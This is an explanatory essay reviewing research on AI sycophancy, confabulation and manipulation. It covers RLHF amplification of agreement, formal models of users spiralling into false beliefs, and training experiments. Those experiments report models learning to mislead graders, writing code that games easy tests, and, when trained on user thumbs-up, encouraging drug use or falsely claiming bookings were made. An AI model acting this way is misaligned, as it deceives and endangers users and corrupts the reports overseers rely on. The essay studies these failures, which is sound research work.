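# Whether growing persuasive ability turns AI sycophancy and confabulation into manipulation

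## Sycophancy, confabulation, persuasion and manipulation, and the claim that links them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. They also sometimes invent facts, which researchers call confabulation or, more often, hallucination. The models have become fluent and persuasive, and many chatbots hold a good deal of information about their users. It is an open question whether these two well-known faults amount to manipulation in a model with such abilities and information.

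Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to stop taking her blood-pressure drug because her readings have been normal for a month. The plan is a mistake, since the drug may well be why the readings are normal. A weak model replies that the plan makes sense and that she knows her own body. A strong model endorses the same mistake but also argues for it. It cites a nonexistent clinical trial in which people her age stopped the drug and stayed well, brings up the tiredness she complained of last week, and drafts an answer to the objection her doctor is likely to raise.

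### The terms

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that the word's older sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human with a motive. A chatbot need not have one. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data, training objectives and design choices. They classify it by whether the model goes along with the facts a user asserts, the judgement she makes or the feeling she expresses. The chatbot in the example could do all three at once by accepting that normal readings prove the drug unnecessary, calling the plan sensible and telling the user that she is right to be fed up with the pills.

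Researchers do not always measure sycophancy the same way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measure agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's actions in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a request for advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise, and counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. Without that condition, a model that repeats a false claim may be doing so only because it lacks the right answer.

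A model confabulates when it presents false or unsupported statements as fact without aiming to mislead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the more common word, hallucination, for the same thing, which it describes as a confident answer that is not true. Sycophancy and confabulation can occur separately. A sycophantic reply may be accurate, as Du and colleagues note, because its defining feature is an orientation towards pleasing the user, and a confabulated reply may please nobody. The two are likely to occur together when a user wants support for something false. No good evidence exists for the woman's plan, so a model can supply it only by making it up.

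Deception means causing a false belief by saying what the model represents as false, or by hiding what it represents as true. ("Represents" is a cautious stand-in for "believes".) The invented trial was therefore a deception only if the model had encoded the trial as fictitious. The model may instead have produced a plausible citation with no such record, and the woman would read the same words in either case. A speaker can also mislead using only true statements, which philosophers call paltering. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about recent, real crashes to keep them off a plane.

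Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, covers any change in what someone believes, wants or does that comes about through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Both fair and unfair persuasion can use personalization, which means adapting a message to information about the particular user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

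### How training can reward agreement and error

A chatbot is typically trained in two stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, and a central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document released with the model in 2023, describes the steps. Human trainers write example answers, which the model learns to imitate. The trainers then rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. Developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how the average rater would judge an answer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot over many rounds towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

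In this loop, only the raters can check an answer against the facts. If they favour answers that share the user's view, the reward model learns that preference and the last step amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out for an idealized version of the process, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it half the time, and that agreement scores one unit higher. After training, the model agrees 73 times in 100 at β = 1 and 88 times in 100 at β = 2. The starting rate matters a great deal, because training multiplies the original probability. A model that agreed only once in 100 times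 before training rises to about 3 in 100 at β = 1.

Training a model to maximize approval can also produce confident-sounding errors, because it reinforces any feature of an answer that wins approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may lead raters to approve wrong answers, and training experiments have since produced misleading answers in much this way. Raters also check only some claims, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a model that can predict which claims people will check might learn to be truthful only about those. Errors can arise even without rater bias because, according to OpenAI, standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

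### When influence counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. For chatbots, the main disagreement is over intent.

The trickery account, which the philosopher Robert Noggle put forward in 1996, requires intent. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by planting a false belief, as Iago does to Othello, or by stirring up guilt that the situation does not merit. Since manipulation lies in the attempt, a chatbot without intentions cannot manipulate, whatever happens to the woman and her blood pressure. *Manipulation and the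 AI Act* (2025) proposes that the law could get round this by imputing an intention to an AI system from the aims of its designers or user, the purpose of the product or its foreseeable effects. That may be enough for a court, but it locates the intention in people and products, so on the trickery account the model itself still does not manipulate.

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them. On one proposal they discuss, the system harms a person if that person would have been better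 off without its action.

Each dimension causes trouble as a requirement. A system may never act on an incentive it has, but a definition that leaves out intent will include accidents, such as a harmful move that a system makes once, at random, while exploring. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, though these are hard to miss. Judging harm requires a view of how the person would have fared otherwise and of which changes are bad. By these measures, a flattering chatbot trained with RLHF scores high on incentive and fairly high on covertness, since few users know what the training rewarded. It also does harm in the drug example,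 so only its intent is in serious doubt.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. He sees it as negligent influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. In one of his cases, a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters reasoned well from sound arguments, so the trickery account has difficulty explaining what went wrong. Klenk counts this as manipulation because revealing reasons played no part in the politician's choice of method. On his account, a chatbot could be accurate and still manipulate people.

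Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, extends the view to machines. Influence must still aim at some effect, but the aim can be a function rather than a mental state. A recommender system functions manipulatively if it shows people whatever holds their attention and does so for that purpose. Klenk connects this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, or speech that is indifferent to truth, and thinks the notion describes generative AI well. He also admits that his view risks classing every such system as manipulative, which would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

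Whether an aimless flatterer can manipulate therefore depends on the account of manipulation. It cannot on the trickery account, while on Klenk's account the answer depends on where the flattery came from. A model that agrees only because its training text was full of agreeable people arguably has no aim even in the functional sense, and Klenk excludes purely accidental influence. But if agreement survived RLHF because raters liked it, then its function is to win approval, not to reveal reasons. Even then, it is unclear what the flatterer manipulates the user *into*. Training selected the agreement for the good rating, and the woman's decision to stop her drug is a side effect that nothing selected for. A strict reader of Klenk could hold that the chatbot manipulates her into being pleased and merely misleads her about medicine. DarkBench, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues describe,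 already counts sycophancy as a manipulative design pattern.

### The claim and its two rivals

How much damage a model does is a separate matter from whether the word "manipulation" fits, and it is easier to test. Let T stand for the strength of a model's tendency to back or invent falsehoods, P for its persuasive skill, and H for the resulting harm, such as a rise in a user's confidence in something untrue. A simple way to write the relation is

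H = aT + bP + cTP

The claim that links sycophancy and confabulation to persuasive ability is that c is greater than zero. Each added unit of persuasive skill then raises harm by b + cT, so the same gain in skill does more harm in a model that often flatters and makes things up than in one that seldom does.

OpenAI put forward an early version of the idea in the GPT-4 system card, and repeated it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), writing that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". It reasoned that users who find a model reliable on subjects they know will also trust it on subjects where they cannot spot a mistake. It observed that GPT-4's errors were more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because of an authoritative tone and partly because they appeared among accurate details, and it expected overreliance to grow with capability. This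 was a developer's reasoning about a model that has long since been superseded, and it concerned confabulation, with sycophancy mentioned only in a footnote. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Their answers are better structured and more coherent, so invented content looks more credible and users have a harder time catching it.

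Persuasive skill may also increase the tendency. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with little power over people has little incentive to change them, because trying would achieve little, while one that can influence them easily will often have such an incentive. If that is right, T and P do not vary independently, and training a more persuasive model could strengthen the habits that make its persuasiveness dangerous.

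A rival view holds that the harm comes from agreement and that skill plays no important part. On this view, the woman had nearly made up her mind before she opened the chatbot and needed only someone to say yes, not a clinical trial, so the weak model's one-line reply removed the last check on her decision. In terms of the equation, a is large and c is close to zero. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is the main source for this view. It also describes a feedback loop that requires no eloquence: people like and trust a system that affirms them, use it more, and rate it well, and developers then train on those ratings. The disagreement is about how much further someone who already holds a belief can be persuaded. Fluent support can add little if she is nearly certain, but it can add more if she is wavering or has yet to face a doctor who disagrees.

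The other rival view is that c may be positive but T will fall as models improve. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* predicted in 2023 that hallucination would become much less of a problem, and OpenAI has said that its GPT-5 model hallucinates significantly less. For sycophancy, the mathematics of RLHF gives this view some support. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost vanishes when the starting model is confident of the answer whatever the user thinks, and a more knowledgeable model should be confident more often. But OpenAI warned in a footnote to the system card that sycophancy can get worse as models grow. Also, if a model learns to be accurate mainly where people check, it will look more trustworthy than it is.

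Harm can rise even as T falls, if T falls too slowly. Suppose a weak model backs 40 of 100 mistaken plans, and its support persuades one in ten of those users to act, or 4 people. A stronger model that backs only 10 plans but persuades three in ten would lead 3 people to act, a small improvement. If it backs 20, it would lead 6 people to act, doing more harm than the weak model despite backing half as many mistaken plans.

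### What each kind of evidence could show

In a formal model, researchers specify an idealized user and chatbot and derive what happens. This can show that an interaction is possible and which assumptions produce it, but not how large it is among real people. Training experiments can provide evidence about T, because researchers can reward a model for winning approval or for changing minds and see whether flattery and invention increase. If the users in the experiment are simulated, the result depends on how closely they resemble real users.

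Experiments with human participants come closest to a direct test, and the right design has four groups, with chatbots that are agreeable or neutral and either plain or persuasive. Suppose that, compared with the plain neutral chatbot, agreement alone raises belief in a false claim by 5 points on a 100-point scale, persuasive skill alone by 2, and the two together by 15. The separate effects add up to 7, so the remaining 8 points are the interaction. An experiment that varies only agreement or only skill cannot measure this interaction, however large its sample. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one and, in some of its studies, a challenging one, because agreeing with people and failing to challenge them may have different effects. Experiments cannot ethically test whether a chatbot can talk volunteers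 out of taking drugs they need, and short sessions will miss effects that take months.

Tests that score only a model's text show how often it flatters or makes things up. Akbulut and colleagues call how often a model behaves manipulatively its "propensity" and how well this works on people its "efficacy". They insist on measuring the two separately, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. Records of everyday use show how often people get such replies outside the laboratory. These records are poor evidence of cause, because people who seek out an agreeable chatbot may differ from those who do not. The companies that hold the data also have no obvious incentive to share it with outsiders.

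Reported incidents and lawsuits can document harms that no experiment could ethically produce, sometimes with the full conversation. A chat log may show a model agreeing with one person, making things up and tailoring its replies to them over several weeks. But nobody can rerun those weeks with a less fluent chatbot to see whether the harm would still have occurred. Cases also reach the courts and the press because they are severe, so they are poor evidence of how common such harm is.

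## Formal models of a user and an agreeable chatbot

In February 2026, Chandra and co-authors, of MIT and the University of Washington, proposed a mathematical model of a person talking to a flattering chatbot. They wanted to know whether sycophancy can cause a delusional spiral, a conversation in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief as the chatbot keeps confirming it. Their simulated user reasons correctly from what she reads and what she assumes about the chatbot, but she can still become almost certain of something false.

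### How the model works

The user and the bot discuss a single yes-or-no question. In the blood-pressure example, it could be whether the woman still needs her drug. She does, but she starts out giving each answer a probability of 0.5. Each relevant fact is weak evidence, favouring the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5. Every round of the conversation has four steps.

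1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that she can stop the drug, she has a 70% chance of arguing for stopping.
2. The bot draws k new facts. In the simulations, k is 2.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the bot replies with whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of its facts at random.
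4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A fact that favours the false answer has a probability of 3/5 if that answer is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds on the false answer by 1.5. A fact that favours the true answer divides them by 1.5. The user does this arithmetic perfectly, and her only mistake is to assume that the bot always picks its fact at random.

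Chandra and co-authors ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became more than 99% confident of the false answer.

### Inventing bots and truthful bots

In the basic version, a sycophantic reply can be made up. Such spirals almost never happened at π = 0, though an unlucky run of true but misleading facts occasionally produced one. They became significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users spiralled, according to The Decoder's news report on the work, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. Half is expected because at π = 1 no true information reaches the user, so the conversation amplifies whichever way the user happened to lean in the first few rounds.

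Chandra and co-authors also simulated a bot that confabulates without being sycophantic, making things up at random whatever the user thinks. It caused spirals too, but at every value of π above zero it caused significantly fewer than the bot that makes things up to match the user's opinion. Confabulation was therefore harmful by itself, and more harmful when combined with sycophancy.

A third bot can report only facts it has drawn, but when sycophantic it picks the one that best supports the user. It resembles a chatbot that looks up documents before answering but has still been trained to win approval. Spirals were rarer with this bot than with either of the bots that invent facts, but they still increased with π, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1. In effect the bot palters, meaning that it misleads with true statements, and chatbots have also done this to human participants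 in experiments.

Warning the user also helped. An informed user suspects the bot of flattery but does not know how much, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and learns about π and the question together. If the bot flatters nearly all the time, she notices, discounts what it tells her and stays close to 50%. Her risk from an inventing bot was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from about 0.6. With a truthful bot, her risk kept rising with π, and she did worse than with an inventing one. The Decoder notes that Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case is among the reported incidents, also recognized the flattery, but the chatbot still drew him in.

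Chandra and co-authors suspect that a chatbot that flatters by selecting true facts is harder to detect than one that invents them. Arithmetic based on their settings supports this. If an undecided user's opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong, an impartial bot's reply will match it half the time, while a bot that always flatters and invents will match it every time. An impartial bot would produce ten matches in a row in only about one in 1,000 conversations, so the user soon detects the bot that invents. A truthful flatterer with two facts to choose from finds a supporting fact 84% of the time when the user is right and 64% when the user is wrong. On average it contradicts the user about one time in four, so it looks much more like an impartial bot.

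### Persuading someone who knows the game

Economists had already shown that a listener can fully understand a persuader's strategy and still be swayed. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation but can choose how to design it. The design that produces the most convictions returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people receive a "guilty" result. Each of them is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

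The judge's beliefs are correct on average. She puts guilt at 50% in 60 of 100 cases and at zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Bayes' rule guarantees this average, but Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that it doesn't otherwise limit the persuader, who can spread her beliefs around the average however he likes.

By the same mathematics, if Chandra's informed user is right about how the bot works and how likely each value of π is, she will pass 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over those values. This limit does not apply to the naive user, because she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. But real users cannot know the true spread of flattery rates, and even a small risk can affect many people. Chandra and co-authors quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

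The prosecutor wants convictions, whereas Chandra's bot has no goal. It only matches the opinion it has just received, and would support the true answer as readily as the false one. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that does have a goal. The bot observes whether a user needs support and gains whenever she keeps talking. Suppose that 30% of users need support, and that a user stays if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she needs it. The bot's best policy, like the prosecutor's, is then to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to tell 3/7 of the others the same thing.

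Pahuja and colleagues found that this deception leaves the average user no worse off by her own measure, but only if she knows the bot's policy and the bot lies just often enough to leave her indifferent between staying and going. They also gave the user some private sense of how she feels. If that sense is right 80% of the time, a bot that wants to be believed even by users who feel fine can lie only a quarter as often. This limit holds because the bot cannot see her private feelings and adapt its message to them. A chatbot that has read months of her messages might be able to, which is one way personalization could make an existing tendency to mislead more effective.

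### Where persuasive skill and wide knowledge enter

Chandra and co-authors did not vary persuasive skill, but their model could represent it as how strongly each reply moves the user. The following figures are illustrative calculations from the model, not results from the paper. Each confirming reply multiplies the odds on the false answer by 1.5, so moving a user from 50% to above 99% takes 12 more confirming replies than contrary ones. If a more fluent bot made each reply seem like stronger evidence than it is, so that the user multiplied the odds by 3, it would take only five more confirming replies than contrary ones.

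The same arithmetic can fill in the four-group design that would test for an interaction. It gives the share of naive users who ever pass 99% confidence in the false answer:

| Bot and length of conversation | Plain replies (odds × 1.5) | Convincing replies (odds × 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial, 12 rounds | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Always flatters and invents, 12 rounds | 9.4% | 49.3% |
| Impartial, no limit | 0.8% | 13.2% |
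| Always flatters and invents, no limit | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Over 12 rounds, flattery alone adds 9.4 points and convincing replies alone add 4.5, but together they add 49.3, about 35 more than the sum of their separate effects. In the equation H = aT + bP + cTP, the interaction coefficient c is therefore large and positive. If the conversation can go on forever, c becomes negative, because the plain flatterer already misleads half its users and a more convincing one only does so sooner. Within this model, skill makes flattery more dangerous in short conversations, while the rival view that agreement does the harm by itself fits very long ones better.

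The model represents wide knowledge by k, the number of facts the bot has to choose from in each round, and k matters most for a bot that cannot lie. With k = 2, such a bot can find a fact favouring the false answer in 64% of rounds, since the chance that both facts favour the truth is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%. With k = 10, it can find one in 99% of rounds. If the bot always flatters and the conversation has no time limit, about 15% of naive users eventually pass the threshold with k = 2 and about 49% with k = 10. A truthful flatterer that knows enough is therefore almost as dangerous as one that invents facts. For an impartial bot, k makes no difference because the bot reports a random fact however many it has, so knowledge does harm in the model only when combined with flattery.

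*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) reached a related result about human communicators. In its model, a sender has several true reports about some quantity, such as how dangerous a disease is, and passes on exactly one. She wants the listener to act sensibly but also to lean somewhat in her preferred direction. When she has many reports, she tends to send one of the most extreme, even though she very probably has one close to the truth.

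The listener in this model knows both the sender's bias and how many reports she has, so he can correct for the slant and is not misled on average. His estimate is less precise, though, because an extreme report is a poor guide to the truth even after the correction. For some distributions of reports, he does better with a poorly informed source who shares his preferences than with an expert who does not. A chatbot's user is in a weaker position because she does not know how many facts the chatbot left out, and its slant changes with her opinion.

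### Changing the assumptions

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that false certainty can arise even when a model allows any number of hypotheses. Models with only two possible answers could exaggerate the danger, since real users often have many ideas to choose from. In the paper's model, the user tells the bot her current best guess, and the bot replies with an example of the kind she would see if the guess were right. She treats the example as independent evidence. Across a large group of users, the average belief stays the same, but each user becomes more and more certain. If 100 people each begin by giving some false idea a 20% chance, about 20 of them should end up convinced of it. An impartial source would eventually have led everyone to the hypothesis that best fits the truth.

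The lack of outside sources is a more serious limitation. Chandra's user never asks her doctor or looks anything up. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a version in which belief changes continuously and the user has a natural tendency to drift back to where she started. Let L be the logarithm of the odds on the false belief. In the balanced case, where she has no prior leaning either way, they write

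dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. The second is the pull back to the middle, which grows quickly as L moves away from zero. If a is less than 2r, the pull is stronger than the feedback and she returns to an even view. If a is greater than 2r, the even view is unstable, and the slightest lean in either direction grows into a fixed conviction.

The strength of the feedback, a, is the product of how much the bot echoes the user and how much she enjoys the flattery. With r = 0.5, an echo of 2 traps a user whose taste for flattery is 0.6 but not one whose taste is 0.4. Strong, genuine evidence can free a trapped user, but in this model it reaches her through the sources that the bot cites. If the bot chooses those sources to suit her belief, they strengthen the feedback, so she needs evidence that the bot did not select. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest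 that users test a bot by opening several separate conversations on a question they are unsure about, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and checking whether the evidence it offers changes sides.

Other people can be a source of such evidence. A second paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), models users in a social network where each is influenced by her neighbours as well as by a chatbot. In the model, a few well-connected "teachers", who learn the truth and ignore social pressure, could lead the rest out of a shared delusion. Under a fixed budget, a few teachers who learned fast worked better than many who learned slowly, provided that the teachers began with a strong enough false belief. The paper checks its formula against simulated networks, but not against any real community.

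Adding more users does not always help, however. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled many users who trust one AI system while the system learns from all of them. Each user treats the system's view as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own, so she counts the same evidence twice. With N − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief once (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's view and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking works against this, as does knowledge that AI systems acquire independently of people.

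Chandra's bot also keeps the same sycophancy rate throughout, whereas developers retrain real chatbots on what users like. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the rate rises with the user's satisfaction. Spirals then develop faster, and sycophancy can emerge in a bot that nobody designed to flatter. Sycophancy that emerges this way still lacks the intent that the trickery account of manipulation requires.

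### From possibility to frequency

The numbers in Chandra's model are assumptions rather than measurements. Different choices for the likelihoods (2/5 and 3/5), the number of facts per round (two) or the threshold (99%) would give different rates of spiralling. One could try to estimate π from a test of real chatbots, but the result would depend on what counts as sycophancy. In a test of medical and mathematical questions cited by Batista and Griffiths, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The larger figure includes cases in which deferring to the user did not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so using it for π could greatly overstate how often a chatbot supports a falsehood.

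The simulations show that users can spiral without being stupid or thinking wishfully, and that a chatbot's agreement is enough to start a spiral. They cannot show what share of real users spiral, as The Decoder also points out. Chandra and co-authors present their perfect reasoner as a best case, on the grounds that real people should do worse. That is plausible for people who trust too readily, but real people also get bored, forget, change the subject and talk to their families, none of which the model includes.

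*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real behaviour by fitting a statistical model to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each of the 390,447 messages according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers estimated how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of another, and how quickly that influence faded. The statistical model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user than when influence ran only from user to chatbot. The user had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, whose influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer.

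The largest average effect, though, was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. They multiplied the odds of a further delusional message by about 3 on average, compared with about 1.5 for the chatbot's effect on the user. Chandra's bot lacks this effect because it responds only to the user's latest opinion and would switch sides as soon as the user did. A real chatbot could keep a delusion going after the user begins to doubt it because it sticks to what it wrote earlier, not because it is sycophantic or skilled at persuasion.

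Mehta and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they don't represent users in general. The labels record what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. The method shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, but something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could produce the same pattern by influencing both.

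## What models learn when training rewards approval or changed minds

Chandra and co-authors chose how often their simulated chatbot flattered users, but a real chatbot's rate comes from its training. Experiments can show how much rewarding approval or changed minds raises that rate, and whether confabulation rises with it. A few also measure persuasive skill.

### Convincing graders without being right

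*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In a reading task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check human graders' judgments against them.

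They trained the reading model twice, with different rewards. One reward model imitated people's judgements of such arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that human graders mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own. In the final evaluation, thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to grade each reading answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to grade each program.

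| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. Graders' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run, and their acceptance of faulty programs rose by 18.3 points. On the reading task, acceptance of wrong answers rose far more than acceptance overall, which suggests that training made mainly the wrong answers more convincing.

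The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The later ones were more convincing, and one grader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up to support it. The models' programs also became more tangled after RLHF, so graders relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty code often passed.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the reading task, the reward model never received the story, so it could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off so early that about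 86 to 88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer, by GPT-4o's assessment. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing "A" almost every time or "B" almost every time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then re-ran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could take in the whole story, a reward model that could see it too, and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they restored the missing-story faults and kept their other changes, the model again learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the prompting must have contributed to the original result.

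The critics did not re-run the other reading version, the programming task or the study with human graders. They did find milder faults in the programming task, such as a length limit that cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told them it had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, since real graders often cannot read everything either. The original paper does not mention this choice and presents the set-up as standard practice.

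The human measurements still hold, but they show only what a model learns when neither it nor its reward model can check the facts. It learns to sound right, and people who have the facts in front of them but little time accept more of its mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and the wrong answers from these models misled graders far less often. The critics accept that rewarding human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. They doubt that these experiments show how strong the incentive is when paid annotators rate the answers in a properly working system.

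### Whether raters reward flattery

The strength of this incentive depends on how much raters prefer agreement. Researchers at Meta measured that preference in three large collections of human comparisons between answers (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set built to capture diverse values across five countries. Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

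These figures weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. One exception is when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Annotators then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to what the annotators thought they were doing. Someone voting for a favourite on an open website may judge differently from someone taking part in a study about values.

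Training can greatly amplify a weak average preference. Shapira and colleagues show that RLHF can increase agreement with falsehoods even if corrections earn more reward on average. This happens when a few agreeing answers score extremely highly, because strong optimization favours the highest-scoring answers. In their computational experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose penalizing agreement in the reward just enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its level before training.

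Developers increasingly use a language model in place of a human rater, which gives the bias another way to enter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring instructions that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, then used them to train a small model. This model inappropriately went along with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values produced changes in both directions.

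### Rewards from users

Paid annotators usually rate answers to other people's questions, while users rate answers about their own lives from a chatbot that can see who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens if developers train on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, as OpenAI has since done with ChatGPT. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then trained the model to respond more as it had in the well-rated conversations and less as it had in the badly rated ones, and used the updated model in the next round.

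The simulated conversations took place in four environments:

- In therapy talk, a user says that he wants to do something harmful, such as going back to a drug, and likes replies that support him.
- In booking assistance, the chatbot tries to book a ticket for the user but the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure.
- In action advice, a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rates later replies more kindly if he goes ahead.
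- In political questions, a user reveals his opinions and likes agreement.

Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four chatbots. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking chatbot falsely claimed to have made bookings, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The action-advice chatbot left out the risks, which made the user more likely to go ahead. This goes beyond agreement, because the action-advice user has no settled view to agree with and the booking user wants a real ticket. Training on the same reward led the model to flatter, leave things out or report things that never happened, depending on which earned a thumbs up.

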